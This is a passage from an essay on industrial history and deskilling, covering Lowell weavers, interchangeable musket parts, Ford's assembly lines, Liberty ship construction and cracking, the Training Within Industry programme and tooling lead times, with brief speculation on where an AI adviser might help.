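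Output per weaver showed no clear rise until early 1844, which fits slow learning better than sudden effort. Some historians of Lowell have argued that the weavers were simply working harder, but Bessen answers that the reward for effort was highest in the first months after the change, before the mills cut the rate they paid per yard. Effort still has to be guessed from the cloth and wages recorded in a payroll book.

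*Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (Bessen 2003) adds that before 1842 most of the weavers were literate farm girls who stayed only a while. Afterwards the mills increasingly hired local people, many of them Irish and some illiterate. Literate workers learned faster, but local workers stayed longer, which was worth more when weavers had to learn to run three looms. *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?* (Bessen 2011), a direct reply to the deskilling thesis, concludes that mechanisation removed some tasks, along with the skills they needed, but made skill more valuable in the tasks that remained.

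Other textile records mostly support him. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, argues that the first English cotton mills relied on children because adults with no factory experience were of little use in them. As the industry grew, so did the supply of experienced adults, and the share of children fell before any effective law required it. This is a reason to be careful when using the makeup of the workforce as evidence about skill. Goldin and Sokoloff (1982), in *Women, Children, and Industrialization in the Early Republic*, estimate that women and boys went from about 10 percent of the manufacturing workforce in the north-eastern United States early in the nineteenth century to over 40 percent by 1832. That rise shows whom the new methods let in, but not how long they took to become good at the work.

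Bessen's evidence on weavers is consistent with the finding that factories needed fewer craftsmen. A farm girl could start work at a power loom without an apprenticeship and become proficient within a year. She still had to learn a real skill, though a narrower one than a craft, and much of it was spotting trouble early and deciding which loom needed her attention first. An AI watching the looms through cameras could plausibly do that part for her, but it could not make her tie threads any faster.

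Mills could also employ slow learners if they organised the work to suit them. Leunig (2003), in *Piece rates and learning*, found that spinners in New England around 1905 also learned a great deal on the job, yet high turnover reduced the mills' productivity only slightly. The mills could vary the number of machines per worker, and they paid by output, so a beginner did not raise the cost of each unit. This made them willing to hire almost anybody.

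### Muskets that fit together

Surveys and payrolls describe work that has already been redesigned, so only the histories of particular factories show how long the redesign took. The longest of these histories is that of gun making.

Jefferson saw interchangeable musket locks in Paris in 1785. American makers took about sixty years to produce a standard army musket with interchangeable parts. In 1798, Eli Whitney promised the government 10,000 muskets within about two years. He delivered the last of them in 1809, and parts from the surviving guns don't interchange.

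John Hall got further at the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, in Virginia, where he began work in 1819 on a contract for 1,000 rifles of his own design. He spent more than five years on them, much of it building machines, fixtures and gauges. The historian Merritt Roe Smith describes the work in *Harpers Ferry Armory and the New Technology* (1977). Each part went through many machines, and somebody had to position it afresh at each one. If the second fixture holds the part by a surface that the first machine cut, any error in the first cut carries over into the second, and the errors build up over a dozen operations. Hall chose one reference point on each part and made every fixture locate the part from that point.

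Gauges showed whether each piece was within its limits. Gauges wear, so the armouries kept a master set to check the ones in daily use. When government inspectors examined Hall's rifles in 1826, they took a batch apart, mixed the pieces and reassembled them on new stocks. By 1834 Simeon North, a contractor in Connecticut, was making rifle parts that would fit Hall's. The national armouries did not achieve interchangeable parts for the ordinary musket until the 1840s.

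The wooden stock was quicker to solve. In 1819 Thomas Blanchard patented a lathe in which a wheel traced the surface of a finished stock while a cutter, moving with it, carved the same shape into a new piece of wood. The operator didn't need to know how to carve. According to figures Wright collected in the 1880s, which Atack and colleagues repeat, one worker with hand tools turned and fitted a single musket stock in a ten-hour day. Three workers who divided the job among specialised machines did 125 to 150, or 40 to 50 times as many each.

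It is hard to say how much of the sixty years was unavoidable. Hall and his rivals had to invent milling machines and methods of measurement that any toolroom now has, so nobody starting today would face the same delay. The army wanted guns it could repair from spare parts, and it paid for decades of trials that might have ruined a firm selling to the public. People also wrote this case down because it succeeded, and workshops that spent ten years on gauges and then gave up have left fewer records.

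### Highland Park

When Ford began experimenting with moving assembly lines in 1913, its Highland Park factory near Detroit already had interchangeable parts and special-purpose machine tools. This makes the changes in assembly easier to see than in a factory that was changing everything at once. Ford first tried the method on the magneto, which generated the current for the engine's spark. Previously, one worker at a bench had assembled each magneto. Ford's engineers split the job into 29 operations and had the workers pass each magneto along. The chassis followed later that year.

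Henry Ford gives the results in his memoir, *My Life and Work* (1922). Each time is the total for all the workers on a unit.

| Product | Arrangement | Labour time |
|---|---|---|
| Magneto | One worker does everything | About 20 min |
| | 29 operations along a line | 13 min 10 s |
| | Line raised by eight inches | 7 min |
| | Line speed adjusted | 5 min |
| Chassis | Chassis stays in one place | 12 h 28 min |
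| | Rope pulls it past piles of parts | 5 h 50 min |
| | Waist-high line, smaller tasks | 1 h 33 min |

In the rope trial, six assemblers walked alongside the chassis for 250 feet and picked up parts on the way. This crude version saved more than half the time, before anyone had built a proper conveyor. Raising the magneto line so that workers no longer had to stoop saved nearly half of the remaining assembly time there, and nobody had to learn anything new. An instruction card could not have had the same effect while the line was still too low.

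These records measure speed, and a faster job isn't necessarily one that a novice can do. Ford doesn't say whether the man who built a magneto in twenty minutes needed a week or a year to learn the job, but he does list how long people took to become proficient in the jobs at his factories by the early 1920s.

| Time to become proficient | Share of jobs |
|---|---|
| Up to one day | 43% |
| One day to one week | 36% |
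| One to two weeks | 6% |
| One month to one year | 14% |
| One to six years | 1% |

Ford's list of training times comes closer to measuring deskilling than anything in the 1899 survey, because it records training rather than job titles. A matching list from 1908 would make it more useful. Another limitation is that Ford was proud of the system and his company set the standard of proficiency. Toolmakers and die sinkers, whose work the other jobs depended on, needed the longest training.

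The hiring figures suggest that the list wasn't wildly wrong. Labour turnover in 1913 was about 370 percent, so each job changed hands every fourteen weeks on average. Ford writes that the company had to hire about 53,000 people a year to keep 14,000 jobs filled. Output at Highland Park still rose. A factory that needed six months to train each worker, as the Lowell mills did, could not have run with that much turnover.

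Turnover was still expensive. In January 1914 Ford roughly doubled the basic pay, to five dollars a day for those who qualified, and in 1915 the company hired only about 6,500 people. Ford had several motives for the raise, and historians argue about them. But if newcomers had been as good as the workers they replaced, the company would have had less reason to pay people to stay. High turnover also shows that the work was unpleasant and easy to leave, but not that it was easy to learn.

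A line like this also committed Ford to one product. The company had to stop production for months when it replaced the Model T in 1927.

Ford's list also shows how little training time better instruction could have saved in most jobs. Even the best teacher could have saved the company no more than a day per worker in 43 percent of the jobs, and no more than a week in another 36 percent. An AI adviser on such a line would have helped most with the remaining fifth, especially the 15 percent of jobs that took at least a month to learn, where the engineers had not managed to remove the need for skill.

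## Liberty ships: prefabrication, new welders and cracked hulls

Before the Second World War, many shipbuilding jobs took months or years to learn. Yards built ships to order, so about half of their mechanics counted as skilled workers, according to *Ships for Freedom*, a wartime government text. At one point, public employment offices could fill fewer than 2 percent of the openings for loftsmen, who draw a ship's parts at full size so that others can cut them.

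The United States decided to build cargo ships by the thousand. Shipyard employment rose from 168,000 in June 1940 to 1.72 million in December 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945). Most of the new workers therefore had to be novices. The main product was the Liberty ship, a slow, plain freighter 441 feet long. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) counts 2,580 standard Liberty ships from 16 yards over four years, by far the longest production run of any ship design.

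### Moving the work off the hull

In the traditional method, which Quivik (2004) describes in *Kaiser's Richmond Shipyards*, workers carried steel parts one by one to the slipway, the sloping berth from which a yard launches a ship. They held each part against the unfinished hull, marked it, took it back to the shop to be cut and shaped, brought it out again, filed it until it fitted, and usually riveted it on. Each part fitted only the ship it was made for, much like the parts of a handmade musket.

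To cut a part without holding it against the hull, workers need to know its exact shape in advance. The naval architects Gibbs & Cox adapted a British design and made the drawings more detailed so that novices could follow them, according to AJOT's *Book Review* of Frederic Lane's history of the programme. Workers then made wooden templates, which Time's *Technological Revolutionist* compared to paper dress patterns, and laid them on the steel. A template goes further than a detailed drawing, which is still a form of instruction, because the cutter only has to follow the template's edge.

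Once the parts fitted reliably, workers could do most of the building away from the hull. They welded together bows, sterns and whole slices of the ship on the ground, and cranes lifted them into place. The industrialist Henry Kaiser, who had built dams but not ships, left plenty of room for this at his yards in Richmond, California. In November 1942 one of the yards assembled a hull from only 97 units and did almost three-quarters of the welding before the units reached the slipway. The ship took seven days from keel-laying to delivery, though this was a publicity stunt, and the yard's next fastest ship took 25 days.

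Working on the ground also made welding easier. Molten metal runs downwards, so a weld above the welder's head is much harder to make than one below. At Richmond, raised jigs held the plates at a convenient height. Welders did as many joints as they could from above, and then a crew turned the piece over so the welders could do the other side the same way.

Replacing rivets with welds removed another difficult task, lining up the holes in two plates. This was the same problem as with the bracket and the machine frame, repeated thousands of times. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that riveting required workers to punch, drill and ream all those holes and to align the plates much more precisely than welding did. Most of the emergency yards still riveted some joints, but American yards welded about 85 percent of their joints.

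Some parts could not be cut in advance. Richmond's pipefitters prepared the engine-room piping in a full-size model with a wooden dummy engine, but the pipes did not always fit a real engine room, where the steel might have warped. They therefore fully attached the connecting collar at one end of each pipe and only lightly welded the collar at the other end, for someone on the ship to adjust. Shaping the ship's ribs changed even less. Crews still heated steel bars red hot and bent them with sledgehammers, although they could now make a stock of each shape.

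### Eight days of training

More than 90 percent of the workers at Marinship, a yard near San Francisco, had never worked in a shipyard or in their new craft before, according to the yard's president, quoted in AJOT. Women made up 10 to 20 percent of the workforce in most yards by 1944–45. In June 1944, they were a majority of the students at one welding school, according to the shipyard newspaper The North Carolina Shipbuilder (1944).

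Training took days or weeks. Clawson trained for eight days before she welded on ships, as she recounts in *Shipyard Diary of a Woman Welder* (1944). The yards at South Portland, Maine, offered newcomers a choice of over 60 positions and enrolled them in 30-day programmes, according to the Historical Marker Project's *The Work Force*. One Richmond recruit started as a helper, took a blueprint-reading class and then a seven-week course, and qualified as a first-class shipfitter. Shipfitters position steel parts before welders join them.

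The jobs were narrow enough to make this possible. Time reported that each worker had to learn only one operation, while an old-fashioned shipwright had mastered a dozen or more. Richmond's handbook of job descriptions split the work of a joiner, a kind of carpenter, into thirteen jobs, with one person installing doors and another installing furniture. It also divided the people who attached loads to cranes into three grades. The lowest handled steel in storage and some of the steel in the shop, and only the highest handled delicate machinery.

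Welding remained the most common job, employing over 15 percent of all shipyard wage earners. Clawson writes that after eight days of training, she and the other new welders had trouble setting their machines and recognising when they were too hot or too cold. A bad setting made the day harder than a lot of welding did. A colleague asked why the school didn't let them practise on the same things they would weld in the yard. In 1943 Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, advised the yards to do much the same, but some resisted.

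An AI watching the arc could probably have told Clawson that her machine was too hot, and she would only have had to turn a dial. Few problems in the shipyard were better suited to advice. Holding the electrode steady still took practice, even though the jigs made it easier by putting the joint in a better position.

The narrow jobs also made more work for supervisors. Yards quickly promoted anyone with relevant experience, and the government ran short courses on how to teach a job. In May 1942 an official complained that he saw more loafing at Richmond than at any other yard on the coast. He blamed much of it on poor supervision and on men who didn't know what to do. An AI that told workers where to go next might have helped with this, even without improving their welding.

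Most of this deskilling did not show up in job titles. In June 1943 the Pacific yards classed 49 percent of their workers as first-class craftsmen, while the Atlantic yards, which had much longer shipbuilding experience, classed only 20 percent as such. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the difference partly to west coast labour agreements that recognised only one class of craftsman. Anyone who measured skill by title, as economists had to do with the 1899 survey, would have concluded that the newest yards had the most skilled workforce.

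### What brought the hours down

The California Shipbuilding Corporation, or Calship, started building its yard in Los Angeles in January 1941. Its first Liberty ship took 1.73 million labour hours and 273 days. Its best, in June 1943, took 406,000 hours and 31 days, and its last, in May 1944, took about 475,000 hours and 48 days.

Other yards improved similarly. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, the first ten ships from each yard averaged 1.31 million hours each. The fifth group of ten averaged about half as much in the yards that built that many. The four largest yards had reached 396,000 hours per ship by their two-hundredth ship and improved very little over the next hundred.

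Economists usually explain these figures by "learning by doing", meaning that a yard gets better at building ships by building them. Workers become quicker, as Bessen's weavers did, and managers find better methods. Leonard Rapping estimated the effect in 1965 with data from fifteen yards and this equation:

y = A · e^(λt) · W^α · L^β · Y^γ

Here y is the tonnage a yard delivers in a month, W is the number of slipways in use, L is the hours worked, and Y is everything the yard has delivered so far. The term e^(λt) allows for progress that comes with time alone, and A is a constant. The exponent γ measures learning, and Rapping's estimates of it averaged 0.23. Since 2 to the power of 0.23 is about 1.17, a yard with twice as much past output would deliver about 17 percent more from the same slipways and hours. Once he accounted for past output, time itself made no significant difference. The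 economist Robert Lucas later called the Liberty ships the best evidence he knew of for how productivity changes on the job.

Thompson argues that W is a poor measure of a yard's equipment. The number of slipways hardly changed, but the yards kept adding cranes, workshops and welding machines. Calship's first two grants, in January and April 1941, paid for fourteen slipways and their supporting facilities, but were only a third of the money the government eventually approved for the yard. Another $2.8 million followed in January 1942 for prefabrication buildings and welding equipment. The yard had already started fifty ships by June 1942, when it got $1.9 million, mostly for cranes that could lift larger sections.

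Investment therefore grew along with past output, which makes their effects very hard to separate. When Thompson fitted Rapping's equation to Calship alone, the exponent on past output was 0.30. When he replaced past output with total investment, the exponent was 0.34. Because the equation works about equally well with either one, it can't be used to tell whether the yard improved through practice or through added equipment such as cranes.

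Some of the investment may itself have come from learning, if managers bought what experience had shown they needed. Admiral Howard Vickery, vice-chairman of the Maritime Commission, which ran the programme, told Congress that requests for money often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted". Thompson replies that the big additions came with big orders. Calship won a contract for 109 more ships on the day the government approved the January 1942 spending, and one for 60 more on the day it approved the June spending. The orders explain why the money arrived, but not how anyone knew to buy larger cranes. More than a quarter of the later investment was mainly for switching to a different ship, the Victory, so it does little to explain why Liberty ships got cheaper.

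Workers built the first ships in unfinished yards, which is a further problem for the learning explanation. Vickery testified in August 1942 that it took "about a year to put a yard in and get really producing". The South Portland yard laid its first Liberty keel in September 1941. By early January it had received only five of its seven cranes, three of which worked, and it was building two of its four ships largely by manual welding. At Calship, the twentieth ship took 157 days and the twenty-first, started two weeks later, took 119. Two weeks of learning can't explain a 38-day difference, but the twenty-first ship may have had better access to the new workshops.

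Vickery's year is an estimate from experience, and a redesign on this scale would probably take longer in other circumstances. The government was paying, the country was at war for much of the time, and Kaiser's people were used to enormous construction projects. An AI could presumably have produced the drawings much faster than Gibbs & Cox, which issued up to 10,000 blueprints a day at its peak, but it could not have built the cranes that South Portland lacked.

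Thompson concludes in his 1997 draft that there was almost nothing left for learning to explain, but this depends heavily on his assumptions. He credits the whole improvement over the first twenty ships, a 45 percent fall in hours, to the completion of the yard. For the later ships, he uses past output as an instrumental variable for equipment. This is valid only if past output has no effect of its own on productivity, which is the point in dispute.

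The version he published in 2001 is more moderate. It attributes to investment much of the gain that had been credited to learning, but still leaves learning a smaller role. This is easier to believe, and it fits the view the Bureau of Labor Statistics had reached in 1945. The bureau counted experience among the most important causes, but thought it would not have been enough without well-planned sites, room to assemble large sections, and cranes that lifted 80 tons instead of the usual 20.

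For comparison, *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) examines how demand affected productivity in wartime aircraft plants. The government may have given more orders to plants it expected to do well, so high productivity could have led to large orders instead of resulting from them. Ilzetzki therefore uses the number of aircraft of the same broad type, such as bombers or fighters, that all the other plants were making, since this depended on the needs of the war and not on how well one plant was run. He finds that an extra 1 percent of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent in the average plant, and that the gain was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants already working closer to their limits.

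Ilzetzki's measure allows for the use of machinery, so extra equipment alone can't explain the result. He has suggestive evidence that busy plants with large orders were more likely than others to replace near-handmade production with standard parts and production lines, to pass work to outside suppliers and to keep absenteeism down. If the shipyards were similar, a good part of what economists call learning was managers redesigning the work because they had no other way to meet their orders.

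### Why the hulls cracked

On 16 January 1943 the Schenectady, a new tanker from one of Kaiser's yards, broke almost in two in calm water at its dock in Portland, Oregon. People heard the noise a mile away. By June 1946 about 15 percent of Liberty ships had also suffered fractures that endangered the ship or could have grown until they did. Thompson counts 63 cracked ships among Calship's 306 standard Liberties, 19 of them with dangerous fractures.

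Thompson has some evidence for blaming the cracks on welders with eight days of training. Among Calship's ships, those that took fewer labour hours were more likely to crack, even after he allows for their time in service and the date the yard started them. As hours per ship fell from 1.25 million to 350,000, the predicted risk of cracking over two and a half years of service rose from almost nothing to nearly a third.

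Some of the welding was bad. Yards paid bonuses for speed, and a few welders laid unmelted metal in the groove between two plates and covered it with a thin weld. A Baltimore court sentenced one of them, a minor, to eighteen months in a reformatory. At Calship, some unskilled welders had skilled friends or relatives take their qualifying tests. In early 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated inspections, told the yards that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more than the perfection needed for full durability.

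After the Schenectady broke, the first report blamed stresses that the order of welding had locked into the steel. The Board of Investigation did controlled experiments and concluded in its final report, after the war, that these stresses were not a material cause. According to Quivik, the report blamed notches, including design features that acted like notches, and steel that cracked easily from a notch, especially in the cold. The square corners of the Liberty's hatches, for example, concentrated the strain. The board found no significant link between fractures and shipbuilders. Kaiser's ships cracked unusually often, but many of them served in the cold, rough North Pacific.

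These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the board compared yards, whereas Thompson compared ships from one yard without allowing for where they sailed. Fewer hours doesn't necessarily mean careless work, since the quicker ships also came from a yard with more automatic welding. Vickery thought welding machines made weaker joints and banned them from the main structural joints on the slipways, but welders at one Richmond yard kept using a machine to join the deck to the hull because they thought it made a better weld.

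Bad welds and brittle steel could also combine to break a hull, since a crack needs a place to start and a material it can spread through. According to the welding research organisation TWI, half the fractures on tankers of the Schenectady's type began in welds away from any awkward design feature. TWI adds that the Schenectady's steel was of a quality known to be acceptable for riveted ships. The square hatch corners had caused no trouble in riveted ships either. When the ore carrier Belle Isle split across the deck in February 1943, the rivets along its sides stopped the crack. Rivets had apparently been limiting crack damage as well as holding the plates together, and the engineers who replaced them with welds had not allowed for this.

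So the redesign caused at least part of the problem, and better training would not have fixed that part. In the spring of 1943 the Maritime Commission ordered changes to the design, and yards reinforced the hatch corners. Thompson estimates that for a ship built in 350,000 hours, the changes cut the risk of fracture from about a third to about a tenth. More careful welding may explain some of that fall, because the yards were paying more attention to technique after the Schenectady. Later the yards fitted strips of steel called "crack stoppers" where cracks tended to spread. Liberty ships with the corrective features suffered no serious failures during the war.

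Even before these changes, the cracks did not cancel out the savings. Thompson estimates that repairs and lost service cost, per ship, no more than 3 percent of the labour that went into the first ship. His estimate relies on rough guesses about how long repairs took, and it leaves out the 26 people who died when welded ships cracked.

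## Training Within Industry: instructing workers in wartime plants

The shipyards gave their new welders a few days of training, but they also changed how they built ships. The best historical case for relying on instruction is Training Within Industry, a free US government programme for companies making war supplies. It ran from August 1940, after the fall of France, to September 1945. Its instructors taught supervisors how to teach, and the supervisors then taught the workers.

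Huntzinger writes in *The Roots of Lean* that the programme started as a consulting service but soon had more requests than its staff could handle. Factories were also so short of experienced people that they were promoting many who weren't qualified to supervise. The programme therefore concentrated on training supervisors. Its three main courses took ten hours each and were taught to groups of about ten. By the end, the programme had issued about 1.75 million certificates, over a million of them for Job Instruction, the course on how to teach somebody a job. Giorcelli (2024) argues in *Creating the "American Way" of Business* that instructing managers let the programme reach more workers than it could have taught directly.

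### Breaking in a new worker

Job Instruction grew out of a four-step method that Charles Allen, a vocational instructor, had used to train shipyard workers in the First World War. An early version appears in the Office of Production Management's *How to Train Production Operators* (1940). It assumes that every operation has one or two "key points", such as a knack, a special motion or a bit of timing, and that the rest goes well if the worker gets these right. Experienced workers use this tacit knowledge without thinking, so the teacher first has to work out what the key points are and put them into words.

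Supervisors later carried the method on a pocket card, whereas Taylor's instruction cards went to the workers. One of the course's demonstration jobs was tying the fire underwriter's knot, which kept electrical wires from pulling out of their housing. AllAboutLean's *JI* gives the breakdown of this job.

| Step | Key point |
|---|---|
| Untwist and straighten the ends | Untwist about six inches |
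| Make the right-hand loop | Cross the wire in front of the main strand |
| Make the left-hand loop | Pull the wire towards you, over the first wire and under the main strand |
| Put the end through the first loop | None |
| Pull the knot tight | Make the ends even |

Besides breaking down the job, the supervisor sets a date by which the worker should have learned it, gets the materials ready, and arranges the workplace the way the worker will have to keep it. The supervisor starts the lesson by putting the worker at ease, finding out what they already know, and standing them where they can see properly. The supervisor then ties the knot while naming the steps, and ties it again while adding the key points. Next the worker ties it several times, explaining first the steps and then the key points, and the supervisor corrects any errors until sure that the worker knows the job. Finally the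 worker does the job alone, knowing whom to ask for help, and the supervisor checks often at first and then less.

This method works well for teaching a knot because the learner can see nearly everything that matters, which is not true of operating a drill press. The Office of Production Management told teachers that workers need practice to become skilled, even after they understand the ideas.

It also advised teachers to step in at once if a mistake could injure someone or damage equipment, but to let the new worker make a few minor mistakes and discuss them afterwards. Taking over too soon or too often would discourage the worker and slow learning. An AI speaking through an earpiece could correct every mistake as it happened, which might be the best way to get today's brackets drilled but a poor way to teach the worker how to drill them.

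### The lens grinders

The first major problem for Training Within Industry (TWI) was a shortage of 350 lens grinders. According to AllAboutLean's *More on TWI Programs*, the final report described a cut in training time from sixty months to less than four.

The sixty months and the four months were for different jobs, so comparing them overstates what instruction achieved. *How to Quickly Multiply Skilled Workers* explains that the programme's team found much of the supposedly difficult work fairly easy. They proposed to train newcomers in fourteen of the easier operations and keep the experienced grinders for the most advanced work. The arsenals and navy yards therefore needed fewer people with the full skill, as Babbage would have predicted.

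Instruction did play a part. An experienced worker analysed each of the fourteen operations, and the idea of key points came from that analysis. Measuring how much the teaching added would require comparing newcomers who learned the same fourteen operations with and without it.

Other plants in the programme similarly combined redesigning work with instructing workers. The Wright Corporation needed 10,000 people for a new aircraft engine plant, 8,000 of them in the machine shop. The first item in its training plan was to break skilled jobs down into production operations, according to Training Within Industry's *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant*. A radio manufacturer studied each job twice, once to split it into parts and once to find the best order for teaching it, according to Training Within Industry's *Upgrading and Fulltime Instructors Solve Problems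 of Expansion in Radio Manufacture*.

### Job Methods and Job Relations

Job Methods, the second course, taught supervisors to redesign work. AllAboutLean's *JM* gives the text of the course's card. The supervisor lists every detail of a job, including small ones that a Job Instruction breakdown would skip, such as where the worker gets the nuts. In the course's example, riveting two plates together took thirty steps. For each detail, the supervisor asks why it is necessary, and where, when, how and by whom it should be done. The supervisor then eliminates, combines, rearranges or simplifies the details. The card's suggestions include hoppers that feed parts by gravity, and jigs and fixtures, instead of hands, to hold the work.

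Supervisors could in principle question anything, including the product design, but the aim was to make better use of the people, machines and materials they already had. The course therefore favoured changes that didn't have to wait for new equipment. For example, a warehouse found a better way to wrap large rolls of cloth and reported that the job took 48 percent less labour.

In the Job Methods course, supervisors were supposed to work out an improvement with others, then persuade the boss and the operators to accept it. AllAboutLean criticises the course for involving the operators so late, since they might have suggested the improvement themselves. Job Methods was also the smallest of the three courses, with about 245,000 certificates.

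The third course, Job Relations, taught supervisors to handle problems with people by getting the facts, weighing them and deciding, acting, and checking the results. Good relations may make people more willing to learn or to accept a new method, but the course did not teach workers a task or redesign their work.

### What the companies' accounts show

Most companies did not receive all three courses, so researchers can estimate each course's effect separately. In *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021) traced all 11,575 companies that applied to the programme and collected their accounts from 1935 to 1955. Only 6,056 received any training, and about 7 percent of applicants received all three courses.

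Training Within Industry was short of instructors, and most of those it had were volunteers on loan from their employers. To save time, the programme prepared each of them to teach only one course. Each instructor served one of 364 local areas, visiting companies in the order in which they had applied. A company might therefore get Job Instruction but not Job Methods because of who had volunteered nearby.

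This comes close to choosing companies by lottery. Size, sales and other characteristics did not predict which applicants would be trained, and the trained and untrained companies were growing at the same rate before the programme. Bianchi and Giorcelli then compared how much each group changed afterwards, among companies in the same county and industry that had applied at the same time.

Within a year of the training, estimated productivity was about 6 percent higher in companies that took exactly one course than in companies that took none, and after ten years it was 27 percent higher. Productivity here means how much a company produces from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. Estimated sales were 5.3 percent higher in the first year, peaked at 21.7 percent higher in the eighth, and were 16 percent higher in the tenth.

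The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. An earlier version, Bianchi and Giorcelli's *Dynamic and Spillover Effects of Management Interventions* (2020), calculated productivity differently and got 4.8 percent in the first year and 36 percent in the tenth. Untrained companies were also more likely to disappear from the data. Only 64 percent of them survived for ten years, compared with 90 percent of trained companies. The main estimates use only survivors, although removing either the best or the worst quarter of the trained companies made little difference.

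The 2021 paper's precise percentages are also harder to trust because it reports that the applicants' factories had 12 million workers in 1939, when all of American manufacturing employed only about 10 million. Some of its figures on company size must be wrong, though such errors would not by themselves create a gap between trained and untrained companies.

Each course changed different things. The table gives differences from untrained companies in the tenth year, converted from the published estimates.

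| Course | Difference in the accounts |
|---|---|
| Job Instruction | 6% less spent on machine repairs, 6% less on injuries, 2.5% more on maintenance |
| Job Relations | 58% more spent on performance bonuses, 24% fewer strikes |
| Job Methods | 10% less inventory, 83% more product lines |

All three courses raised sales and productivity. Job Relations, which covered motivating people and settling disputes, raised them the most, but an AI adviser's work would be closest to what Job Instruction taught.

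Taking a second course helped in some cases. Companies that combined Job Relations with another course had 9.6 percent fewer strikes than those that took it alone, and companies that combined Job Methods with another had 6.8 percent more product lines. Adding a second course to Job Instruction brought no such benefit. Bianchi and Giorcelli suggest that Job Instruction may have required only a formal set of rules.

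The gains also spread to the suppliers and customers of trained companies, whose productivity rose by roughly 4 to 7 percent depending on the course. These firms adopted some of the practices taught in Job Relations and Job Methods, but not those taught in Job Instruction. Managers from different companies may have had little reason to discuss how to train new machine operators.

### Novices and existing machines

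The accounts cover whole companies, so they can't show how soon or how well an individual novice could do a skilled task. They also record little of the teaching. By the tenth year, companies that had taken Job Instruction were slightly less likely than untrained companies to report spending on on-the-job training, perhaps because accountants did not count the time supervisors spent teaching at the machines as a training expense.

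Every company in the study lost workers to the draft, from 13 to 33 percent of its workforce, and those that lost the most gained slightly less from the training than the others. This does not support the idea that the programme worked mainly by making novices productive, since the companies with the most novices should then have gained the most. Much of the gain also came years after the war. The link between draft losses and gains is only a correlation, though, and losing a third of the workforce causes other problems too.

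Archives may hold better evidence on novices. From late 1942, companies had to file forms naming a replacement for each drafted worker and estimating how long that person would take to become fully productive. Bianchi and Giorcelli used these forms to study the workforce and identify suppliers. The estimates might need some correction, because companies could also use the forms to request draft exemptions, which gave them a reason to exaggerate how hard their workers were to replace.

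The study also cannot show what instruction would have achieved without machines already in place. The applicants were established businesses with an average of six plants, and the comparison companies had similar equipment. After the training, the trained companies used about 1 percent less capital than the untrained ones, so they seem to have got more out of the equipment they had. A supervisor could teach a newcomer to run a turret lathe in a few weeks only if the lathe and its tooling already existed.

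### The programme's own figures

Training Within Industry also collected results from the plants, and these look far more impressive. Huntzinger reproduces the percentage of plants that reported an improvement of at least 25 percent.

| Result | May 1943 | February 1944 | September 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher production | 37% | 62% | 86% |
| Shorter training time | 48% | 79% | 100% |
| Manpower saved | 11% | 47% | 88% |
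| Less scrap | 11% | 53% | 55% |

Unlike the accounts, these figures measure training time and spoiled work directly. An electrical manufacturer reported half as many defective products within a month of taking Job Instruction. But the plants were reporting on themselves, through representatives who were also responsible for keeping in touch with the programme. A representative who had persuaded hundreds of busy supervisors to spend ten hours in a classroom would have been reluctant to report that nothing had changed.

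The programme had no untrained plants for comparison either. Many factories were making unfamiliar products in 1943, and even without the training, their output would probably have risen and their scrap fallen as they gained experience, much as the hours per Liberty ship fell. The later percentages may also come from a different or more enthusiastic group of plants than the earlier ones.

The figures on training time can also mislead, because a plant could accurately report faster training after giving its newcomers less to learn. This partly explains why the training time for lens grinders fell from sixty months to four.

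## How long tooling takes and what 3D printing changes

A supervisor could finish the Job Instruction course in ten hours and start teaching the next day, provided the plant already had its machines and tooling. A plant without them has to wait, and Keats, a metal stamping company, says tooling is usually ready 8 to 24 weeks after it is ordered.

### From a drawing to a good part

Suppose the workshop that drilled several hundred brackets gets an order for a hundred thousand and decides to stamp them instead. It might need a die with six stations. A strip of steel moves forward one station with each stroke of the press, and each station punches a hole, trims an edge or makes a bend, until a finished bracket drops off the end. The operator only has to feed the strip and watch for trouble.

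First the customer designs the part. The die shop then decides what each station will do, draws the components, buys and machines the steel, assembles the die and tries it in a press. The first parts are usually wrong. For example, sheet metal springs back a little after a bend, so the die has to bend it too far, by an amount that depends on the steel being bent. Toolmakers also check how well the two halves of the die meet by coating one with blue dye, closing the die and seeing where the dye rubs off. They grind down the high spots and try again, often several times, until the customer measures and approves some samples.

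An injection mold goes through the same stages. Plastic shrinks as it cools, so the designer makes the cavity slightly larger than the part. Toolmakers can easily cut steel out of a mold but can hardly put any back, so when they are unsure of the size, they make the cavity a little too small and enlarge it after the first trial.

The Fabricator, a trade magazine for metalworkers, gives an example of a shop losing time before it cuts any steel. A customer insists on a part with bends too tight for a six-station die. The shop recommends gentler bends, the customer refuses, and the shop spends days trying to make the part anyway. By the time the customer gives in, the shop has used 65 percent of the time it had for designing and building the die. It still has to design the real tool, order materials, machine and assemble the parts, and fit the forming dies by hand, and it finishes six weeks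 late. The example is not a record of one job, but Keats also lists slow customer feedback, late design changes and the queue of other work in the toolroom as causes of delay.

The bracket's drill jig is at the easy end of the range, and a toolmaker could probably make it in a few days once its turn came. Dies for car bodies are at the other end. According to ABIS Mould's *How Much Does A Metal Stamping Die Cost?*, each die in the set for a front wing weighs 20 to 30 tons and needs hundreds of hours of machining. A skilled die maker then spends weeks polishing it by hand so that no mark on the panel shows through the paint. A machine running day and night would take three weeks to do 500 hours of cutting, so the polishing can take as long as the machining.

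Carmakers can't simply start tooling earlier, because they first need to know what they are making. In the programme described by ASM International, a society for materials engineers, production tooling follows a final review, after which engineers may change the car only to pass durability tests or meet regulations. Finished tools may also be in the wrong place. In *A car design odyssey* (Twohig, 2021), a car engineer recalls that an enormous tool for one of his car's main structural parts was in China when the factory that needed it was in Europe. The project was already months late, and shipping the tool by sea would have taken about four more months.

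### The Model A

Ford ended the Model T in May 1927 and had to re-equip its factories before it could build the Model A. Sources disagree on how long the shutdown lasted. Ford says three months, but dates the first production to 27 October, five months after it announced the end of the Model T. Assembly Magazine says the shutdown lasted six months and cost $250 million. Ford bought 4,500 new machine tools, rebuilt others and scrapped thousands.

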